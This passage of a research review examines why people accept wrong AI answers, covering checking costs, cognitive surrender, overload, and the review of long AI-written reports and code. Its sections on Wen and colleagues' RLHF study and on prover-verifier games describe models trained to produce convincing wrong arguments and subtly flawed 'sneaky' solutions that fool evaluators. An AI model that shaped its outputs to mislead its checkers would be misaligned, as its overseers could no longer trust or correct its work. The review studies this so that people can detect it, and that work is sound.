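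Friedman and colleagues' participants caught more errors in medium-length outputs than in short ones, which seems to conflict with the finding here that explanations can make people accept more wrong answers. But even the shortest outputs in that study included some reasoning, so none of them resembled the bare version. Every wrong output also contradicted its own reasoning, so q was 1, and at that value the formula predicts that an explanation does slightly more good than harm.

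The two sets of results can therefore both be true. That doesn't make a medium-length advantage any more likely, because the Theta experiment never compared a 45-word explanation with a 70-word one. The medium-length result may be due to chance. One guess, made to fit that result, is that a contradiction is hard to follow in a compressed explanation and hard to find in a long one.

Researchers who test the same wrong answers at several lengths could write a consistent and a contradictory explanation at each length. If medium length helps because it makes contradictions easier to see, the advantage should appear only with the contradictory explanations. If it also appears with the consistent ones, medium length must help in some other way, perhaps by holding readers' attention long enough for them to recall what they know.

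The same figures give a rough estimate of what happens when a designer shortens an answer by removing its explanation. If the explanation was consistent but false, people would catch about 27% of the errors instead of 17%. If it was contradictory, they would catch about as many as before, because removing it takes away both the encouragement to accept the answer and the evidence that it is wrong. But people would also accept only about 70% of right answers instead of 79%.

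## Why do readers accept an answer without checking it?

In the Theta experiment, most participants never opened a source, and people usually accepted a wrong answer even when its explanation contradicted it. Comparing two figures in one paragraph takes a few seconds, so effort can't be the only reason people don't check. Researchers have suggested that people think checking isn't worth the time, that they leave the whole judgement to the AI, that too much information overwhelms them, and that some people check by habit while others never do. These explanations overlap, and hardly any of the experiments supporting them varied the length of the answer.

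In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on AI advisors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between whether a reader doubts an answer, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. Studies often merge the three, but a person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured the effect on decisions, but few measured doubt or checking directly. Most claims about why people accept wrong answers are therefore inferred from the fact that people accepted them.

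### Weighing the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) took a cost-benefit account of overreliance from behavioural economics. A person can either engage with a task, by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer, or rely on the AI. Engaging takes more effort but may give a better result. People compare the two options, often without noticing, and choose the one that seems worth more. If this is right, overreliance should fall when checking gets easier or when being right matters more.

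Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, most of whom had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced acceptance considerably. The estimated effect was 1.74, apparently in log odds, which would mean the odds of accepting a wrong exit fell to less than a fifth of what they were without the path. The path saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve without help, but in a large one, tracing a path is much quicker than searching for one.

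A second experiment gave people the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), which took more work to use. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. This is the closest the maze experiments come to testing the effort of reading, though the written path changed the format as well as the amount of text. The researchers also recruited the written group later and compared it with participants from the first experiment, so chance differences between the two samples could have contributed to the result.

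Making the error obvious had the largest effect. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results support the account for mazes, where the explanation always exposed the error. In the Theta experiment, only a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers did. Blanchard and colleagues apply the same reasoning to that experiment, suggesting that links to sources make checking easier, whereas an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. This fits the finding that sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mostly made people more likely to accept an answer.

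### How length changes the calculation

A simple formula shows how length could enter the decision. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from any of these studies. Checking seems worthwhile to a reader when

$$p \times q \times L > c$$

Here p is the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, and q is the chance that a check would find the error. L is the loss the reader would avoid by finding it, and c is the time the check takes.

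Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.6 and L is 30 minutes of wasted work. Checking then saves 3.6 minutes on average. At 80 words a minute, which allows for some looking up, an 80-word answer takes 1 minute to check and a 600-word answer takes 7.5. Checking the short answer saves more time than it takes, but checking the long one doesn't. The break-even length is 288 words. Even a check that was certain to find any error would save only 6 minutes on average, less than the 7.5 needed to check the long answer.

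Length could also change p. Steyvers and colleagues found that people are more confident in answers with longer explanations. If the extra text halves p to 0.1, the expected saving drops to 1.8 minutes and the break-even point to 144 words. Readers would then have two reasons not to check a long answer, because checking takes longer and seems less necessary.

But the actual chance of an error may rise with length. Suppose an answer makes one claim in every ten words, and each claim has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An 80-word answer then has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a 600-word answer has a 78% chance. With p at 0.78, checking the long answer saves about 14 minutes and takes only 7.5. A reader who assumes a 20% chance for every answer would check the short one and skip the long one, even though the long one is more likely to contain an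 error. The example exaggerates the benefit of checking if most errors in a long answer are in minor details, because finding one of those saves less than 30 minutes.

The effect on q is harder to predict. An error may be harder to find in 600 words than in 80, but a longer answer also gives the reader more chances to notice that two statements conflict.

A reader who spends one minute checking 80 words picked at random from the 600 covers about 13% of the text. That lowers q to 0.08 and the expected saving to about half a minute, so a spot check is worth that minute only if the reader can guess which sentences are most likely to be wrong.

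### Knowing which answers to check

Many users say they choose what to check. In a qualitative study, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model gives them, 51% said it depends on the situation, and 11% said they never do. One participant was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when the answer seemed illogical. Another checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear.

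That approach works poorly if wrong answers look as plausible as right ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no significant difference in how people verified right and wrong answers in its baseline condition. When the display included the model's uncertainty about its output, people reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. They seem willing to focus their checking where it is needed, but the text of an ordinary answer gives them little help in telling where that is.

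Experience with an assistant does not reliably teach people how often it is wrong, as Jones, Wong and colleagues found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Their participants answered 30 questions on science, facts, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in the early conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in every conversation with others.

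When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues found no advantage from a helpful record. People who never learn the correct answers have no reason to change p in the formula.

Jones and colleagues deliberately used questions that people find hard. In a pretest, students choosing between two options got only 47% right, so participants could rarely tell from their own knowledge that the model was wrong. In everyday use, people sometimes discover an error because a recipe fails or a program doesn't run, but they may never learn that a historical date or a summary of a report was wrong.

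### Handing over the judgement

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people often don't consider whether an answer is worth checking. They call this "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats it as their own. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but still thinks about the result.

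Their experiments used questions with a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. Participants with access to the model consulted it on just over half of the questions. They then followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. These rates give a d′, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong, of about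 0.6. They give a c, which measures bias toward accepting or rejecting advice, of about −1.1, a strong bias toward accepting it.

The effort of checking doesn't easily explain this. Anyone who tries 10 cents in the bat-and-ball question can see within seconds that it's wrong. But the 79.8% overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that tempt people even without it. Participants without the AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who could consult it got 31.5% right when its advice was wrong and 71.0% when it was correct. Access to wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

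Shaw and Nave also infer "surrender" from the final answer, counting it whenever someone consults the AI and then gives the same wrong answer. That would include a participant who thought hard and still arrived at that tempting answer.

Their third experiment suggests that the behaviour depends partly on what people stand to gain. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. This group still followed wrong advice more than half the time (57.7%, compared with 80.0% in the control group), and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). By these figures, d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. People could tell good advice from bad much better than they usually bothered to, as the cost-benefit account predicts. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money, which raised L, from that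 of the feedback, which probably raised p.

A time limit gave less support to the cost-benefit account. If thinking is harder with only 30 seconds per question, people should follow the AI more. In the second experiment, they followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time under the limit and 74.6% without it. However, people who rejected the wrong advice found the right answer themselves less often under the limit.

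Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people answer at all, which Shaw and Nave had not. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In the second, the rates were 44% and 3%.

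The next three experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
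| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (automatic), no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (automatic), money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The researchers chose these questions because the AI almost always got them wrong, so the low accuracy with AI doesn't measure how often chatbots are right. People gave more answers with AI but fewer right ones, so they weren't only filling gaps in their knowledge. Some must have dropped an answer they would otherwise have got right. In Study 2 without money, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

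Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following advice this bad can't be sensible delegation. But the participants didn't know the advice was bad, and they weren't told after each question whether they had been right. Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and a person could reasonably expect a chatbot to do that well on film trivia. When the researchers tried some of the leading models, the models often got most of the questions right. This is Fok and Weld's objection again, that a strategy can be reasonable even when its result is bad. The experiments also didn't test whether another source of answers, such as a search engine or a friend, would reduce "I don't know" responses just as much.

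Money changed behaviour here too, but modestly. In Studies 2 and 3, participants with money at stake consulted the AI less often, and in all three studies they gave more right answers when AI was available. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

### Overload and reduced engagement

On the cost-benefit account, readers decide that checking isn't worth it, whereas with information overload they try to check but fail because there is too much to take in in the time they have. The best-known evidence predates chatbots. In the 2021 version of their house-price study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The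 researchers thought the extra detail had distracted people from what was unusual about the apartment.

This result is a reason not to assume that more detail makes errors easier to see. However, the detail consisted of numbers and weights, not sentences, and the researchers inferred overload from the mistakes people missed.

More help can also make people engage less, even without overwhelming them. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 30 people who took notes on lecture videos. The AI gave them a transcript, short summaries as the lecture went on, or complete structured notes. People scored highest on a later test after using the summaries and lowest after using the complete notes, but they preferred the complete notes because those took less effort. Presumably, people who had to turn summaries into their own notes thought more about the lecture.

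The test measured what people had learned from a lecture, not whether they noticed mistakes in the AI's text, so it provides little evidence about the medium-length answers that Friedman and colleagues had in mind when they cited it. It does support the more general point that people may prefer the form of help that makes them think least.

### Habits and prior trust

Some people may check almost regardless of the answer. In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne's *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions alongside a chatbot that was right on three of them. They could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the wrong one was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which a careful reader could reject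 without a search because it isn't a single animal.

Some participants checked every answer and others never checked. Yazan and colleagues found that prior attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, better explained the decision to check than the answer's properties did. Participants earned 10 pence for each question they answered, right or wrong, so checking earned them nothing extra. Money and time alone don't easily explain why some people checked every time, although those people may have cared more about being right.

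Participants who checked answers with another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. The study didn't assign people to these sources, so other differences between the groups could explain this result. A friendly tone also made people agree more with the chatbot's wrong answers, so length is only one of the features that can affect acceptance.

Shaw and Nave saw a similar division in their second experiment, where 170 of 485 participants consulted the AI once or never. These people trusted AI less on average. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would make them more careful.

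People also differ in how they work with a chatbot. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 participants as they ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip with help from GPT-4. The researchers had planted false information in GPT-4's replies. Participants who let little of it into their final work tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. Those who let in more tended to skip the reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the AI's reply.

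Some of this second group doubted a false statement, asked the chatbot that had made it, and then accepted it anyway. The logs can't show whether copying whole sections causes people to miss errors or whether people who don't intend to check also copy more. Liu and colleagues also set time limits that made the AI's help necessary, which probably encouraged copying.

If checking is largely a habit, a change in length can only affect people who decide case by case whether to check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, about half of users said they check selectively. An experiment that averages over all users would then find a smaller effect than the one on this group.

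### Which explanations have been tested with length?

No experiment here measured whether people check an AI answer less often as it gets longer. The closest tests of the cost-benefit account are the written paths in the maze experiment and the rule sets used by Lage and colleagues. But the written paths also changed the format, and Lage and colleagues told their participants to put accuracy first.

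No study has tested whether the length of an answer affects cognitive surrender. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave short rationales, and Marcoccia and colleagues told theirs to answer briefly. People readily followed these short answers, so shortening answers is unlikely to stop people from deferring to the AI. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a model persuaded people more than a one-line hint stating the answer. The conversation contained far more text, but the model also responded to what each person said, so length may not explain the difference.

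Overload is the explanation that has come closest to a direct test, but the experiment, by Friedman and colleagues, was too small and used only one answer length for each question. The best evidence on differences between users is still Wood and colleagues' comparison of more and less knowledgeable students, which was inconclusive and measured opinions rather than checking.

Reading time can help distinguish between these possible reasons. Readers who try to check a long answer and become overloaded should spend longer on it than on a short one and still miss the error. Readers who decide against checking, or never consider it, should spend about the same time on both. In the Theta experiment, explanations of up to 180 words barely added to the time people spent, which suggests that most people never tried to check the extra text and so weren't overwhelmed by it.

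## What changes when the output is a long document or a large body of code?

A 150-word answer takes about a minute to read, so a reviewer can read all of it. AI systems also write reports of many thousands of words and programs of many thousands of lines, which few people read in full. Reviewers have to choose what to look at, and they miss any errors in the parts they skip. They may read only the AI's own summary. Researchers don't seem to have planted the same errors in short and long AI documents and compared how many errors people find. The available evidence comes mostly from code review, timed tests and automatic checkers.

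### One hour for 20,000 words

Suppose a reviewer has one hour to check a 20,000-word report that contains a single serious error. At 80 words a minute, the checking speed assumed earlier, they can check 4,800 words, or 24% of the report. Their chance of reading the passage with the error is

$$P = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

where w is the probability that the error is in part i of the report, and r is the share of that part they read. Suppose also that 5,000 of the words contain the calculations and claims that the conclusions depend on, and that the error has a 60% chance of being there. The last column assumes that the reviewer recognises half of the errors they read closely. All these numbers are invented.

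| How the reviewer spends the hour | Chance of reading the error | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Passages picked at random | 24% | 12% |
| Only the 5,000 critical words | 58% | 29% |
| Only the other 15,000 words | 13% | 6% |

The choice of passages changes the result more than fourfold. The reviewer could also skim the whole report at 333 words a minute, which would certainly cover the passage containing the error. Skimming would be more likely to catch the error than closely reading random passages if the reviewer recognised more than 12% of errors at that speed, and more likely than closely reading well-chosen passages if they recognised more than 29%.

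Contradictions are harder to find in long output. In the question about Brazil, both population figures were in the same paragraph. If they were on different pages of the report, a reviewer who picked passages at random would have only about a 6% chance (0.24 squared) of reading both.

Checking a random sample works better when a report has many errors. If ten errors are scattered independently, the reviewer has a 72% chance of catching at least one, which may be enough to send the report back. But they would catch only 1.2 of the ten on average, so finding nothing in an hour is weak evidence that a report is sound.

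### What reviewers miss in large code changes

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of 182 open-source projects, cites earlier work in which reviewers paid less attention to the later parts of a change and so risked missing defects there. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers are also more likely to miss critical edits when a change mixes unrelated tasks. Some defects don't appear in the changed lines, because the change breaks something in another part of the program.

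More defects therefore probably get through in a large change than in a small one. It's hard to tell from project records how many more, because large changes also tend to involve more difficult work.

*Does Order Matter?* cites a study by Siy and colleagues in which 75% of the defects found in code review made the code harder to maintain but didn't affect what it did at the time. Review still seems to matter for defects that do affect what the code does. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues that linked low review coverage to more defects after release.

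### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
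|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times the baseline, though not all of the increase was due to AI. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimated that adopting and using AI multiplied output by about 1.46. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request was also longer.

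Reviewers seem more likely to have run out of time for code of every kind than to have given AI code in particular less scrutiny. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change also fell slightly. If less human review had let through many changes that obviously broke the product, users and automatic tests would have exposed the damage, and reverts should have become more common.

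The revert rate says much less about errors that nobody noticed. It is the product of three shares:

$$\text{revert rate} = \text{defective} \times \text{noticed} \times \text{undone}$$

Suppose 8% of changes are defective, people notice half of those defects, and they revert a quarter of the changes in which they notice one. The revert rate is then 1%. If the share of defective changes doubles to 16% and people notice only a quarter of the defects, the rate is still 1%. Having fewer people read the code could cause both the rise in defects and the drop in how many are noticed.

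Developers can also repair a defect with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature, but this check misses fixes by other people and defects that surface later. If reviewers mostly catch hard-to-maintain code, much of the harm from less review might not appear for years.

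The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so it isn't typical, but human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations and found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both AI and non-AI code. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests produced jointly by a person and an AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

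### Reading the summary in place of the work

A reviewer without time to read the whole output may rely on a summary. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), which reports a field study at the Swedish company WirelessCar, identified automatic summaries of complex pull requests as an opportunity for LLM assistance. It didn't test whether people who read a summary miss more defects than people who read the code.

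In the one-hour example, a summary that directs the reviewer to the 5,000 critical words raises their chance of reading the error from 24% to 58%, while one that directs them elsewhere lowers it to 13%. An AI that hasn't noticed its mistake is also unlikely to mention it in the summary.

Omissions are especially hard to catch in a summary, because it has to leave out nearly everything and the reader can't see what is missing. In the reasoning traces that Park and colleagues tested, people noticed a missing step much less often than a contradiction. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some with planted errors. The experts caught 51% of the errors where the AI wrongly reported something and 40% of those where it wrongly left something out. Neither experiment used summaries of long documents, but someone who reads only the summary has even less chance of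 noticing a gap, since they have nothing to compare it with.

### When training makes wrong answers harder to reject

Time limits also make reviewers more likely to accept text that only looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval, or a stand-in for it, makes its errors harder to catch.

In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Reading one in full would have meant reading more than 1,200 words a minute, so the readers could only search for relevant parts. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

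The researchers compared each model before and after training. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one based on people's ratings of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had usually relied on a few simple tests.

| Wrong outputs accepted | Before training | After training |
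|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators made more mistakes overall afterward. The evaluators weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

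The untrained model sometimes defended one answer at the start and the other at the end, which revealed its errors. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated structure, and they often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later reported serious problems with the training. The code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In programming, a 384-token limit on the model's output may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

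Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the test with people.

This criticism makes the experiment poor evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. It does less to weaken the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs when the arguments were more polished. Wen and colleagues didn't isolate length, so their result concerns how convincing the text was, not its length.

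### Training models to write solutions that are easy to check

Training might make errors easier to spot as well as harder. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first showed that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its errors harder to spot. The model got better at school mathematics, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, where the team worked, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as they did judging less optimised ones.

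Their remedy trains a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has these steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so that it learns to resist the latest tricks.

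The prover's reward for a solution is

$$R = \begin{cases} s \cdot V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

V′ is the verifier's score relative to the average for that problem. The sign s is +1 when a helpful prover's solution is correct or a sneaky prover's is incorrect, and −1 otherwise. A helpful prover gets 0.8 for a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average, −0.8 for an incorrect one with the same score, and −1 for any solution that fails to beat the average. It is therefore rewarded only for correct solutions that a weaker model can follow.

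To test whether this helped people, the researchers had 75 paid evaluators judge solutions with a limit of 45 seconds each and no calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgements, after excluding four people who did no better than chance. Evaluators became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as training progressed. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved considerably more problems. A model trained only for correctness solved even more, and the researchers call the difference a "legibility tax".

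The test covered only school mathematics, where the training could rely on known answers, but it is unusual in changing the text itself to suit the person checking it. Ease of checking is also a better target than brevity, because a long solution can be easy to check if each step follows clearly from the last. The same method also produces a "sneaky prover", a model that writes subtle errors. In a smaller pilot with design flaws, people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed.

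*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by having one model work out a rough solution and a "translator" rewrite it as clear steps with the same reasoning and answer. Tests with people would matter because the reader would see only the translation. If the translator tidied up a faulty step, the solution could become easier to read but its error harder to find.

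### AI-written critiques and false alarms

Reviewers can also get a list of possible errors from another AI. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained models to criticise AI-written code. Evaluators preferred these critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

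Recent tests on scientific papers better show how critics perform on long text. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on published AI papers. In a sample of 60 papers, researchers confirmed 263 of its 316 reports as real mistakes (83%). The checker also found 60% of 90 mistakes the researchers had planted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Combining systems would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak didn't count.

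Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters judged that 34% of a sample of planted contradictions didn't fit smoothly into the surrounding text, yet AI reviewers did poorly at finding them. False alarms can be detailed and persuasive. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes AI reviewers that confidently criticised figures they had never received.

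The share of a checker's alarms that are false depends on how many errors the document contains. The checker in *To Err Is Human* raised 53 false alarms in 60 papers, or about 0.9 per paper. If it raised false alarms at the same rate in a document with only one error, and had a 60% chance of finding that error, about 40% of its alarms would be real. A reviewer who gets used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss the real one.

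Critiques also affect where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code either alone or starting from an automated review. Those given an automated review kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it flagged. The automated reviews didn't save them time and helped little with the most serious problems.

In the one-hour example, a checker with a 60% chance of flagging the error would still be far better than choosing passages at random, which gives the reviewer a 24% chance of reading the error. A reviewer who spent half an hour on the flags and half an hour on random unflagged passages would have about a 65% chance of reading it. Spending the second half hour on the critical 5,000 words instead would raise the chance to about 72%. These figures assume that the checker is equally likely to find an error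 anywhere in the report. If it tends to miss the hardest errors or the omissions, reading the unflagged parts is more useful.

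## Which ways of presenting an answer help people catch errors?

In one experiment, people avoided an AI model's mistake about twice as often when a search tool coloured the model's doubtful figures. In another, colouring the facts that an answer took from the question made people accept more wrong answers. Designers can also shorten an answer, split it into steps, attach evidence, or ask users for their own answer first, though the choices that concern length most directly have the least evidence. For each choice, the important measures are how many more errors people catch and how many right answers they reject as a result.

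### Length, order and hidden detail

Friedman and colleagues recommend giving the user a brief answer by default and keeping the rest behind a button or a follow-up question. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes a plain-language explanation first, then the passages that influenced the result, then a ranking of features, but its evaluation is still to come. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a clinical study in which layered explanations reduced overload and supported appropriate reliance. Nobody seems to have compared how many errors people catch when they see the same wrong answers in a short-first version and a full version.

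The idea is older than chatbots and originally had a different purpose. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) suggested that users may benefit from simplified feedback that at first "hides potential system errors", because it helps them form a working idea of how the system works. Hiding errors may suit someone learning to use a new tool, but not someone checking its answers.

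In the Theta experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw no explanation caught somewhat more errors but accepted fewer right answers. Users who never open the hidden detail might do the same. An argument for the answer would probably make those who do open it more likely to accept the answer, so links to sources would be more useful there than an argument.

People seem to read short answers more fully. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants more often read a health chatbot's shorter answers in full and scanned the longer ones, although they said they valued the longer ones. Only one of ten people in the study with longer answers replied directly to the chatbot's clarifying questions, while nearly everyone had done so in the earlier study. Some of those questions came in the middle of the text, where readers who miss a question may also miss a caveat.

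*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found a similar pattern in tutoring. Each extra 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, enough to lower a 50% chance to 44%. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after adjusting for length. The tutor may have written more for students who were already struggling, so these figures don't show that shortening replies would help.

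Whether the answer should come before or after the reasons is also largely untested. Putting the reasons first would let readers form a view before they see the model's conclusion. The closest test is *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, in which 400 US crowdworkers answered questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in photos. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right about half the time, and answered again. One group's advice left out the conclusion, so participants had to work out which option the argument supported or do the last step of a calculation themselves.

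Leaving out the conclusion made people shift their estimates less towards the advice, but it did not significantly change the accuracy of their final answers on either task. A second group saw uncertain words highlighted and a third saw a reminder to verify the information, but neither change significantly affected accuracy. On the law school questions, only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of reliance on right advice to reliance on wrong advice. That ratio can improve without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Each person also answered only four questions, too few to show whether they would eventually ignore the reminder.

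There is slightly more evidence on keeping the reasoning in a separate panel, but none of it is encouraging. In Sun and colleagues' small experiment, the timing of the reasoning made no clear difference. *CHORAL* (2026) tested a system that shows clinicians several interpretations of a patient's health data before its final assessment. Some participants felt more comfortable relying on it because they could see that it had considered several perspectives, even though they hadn't inspected every step. This suggests that a reasoning panel may reassure people who haven't read all of it. On average, clinicians rated the system slightly higher as a clinical reference than a single-agent version (4.68 against 4.34), but the difference could be chance.

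### Highlighting doubtful parts

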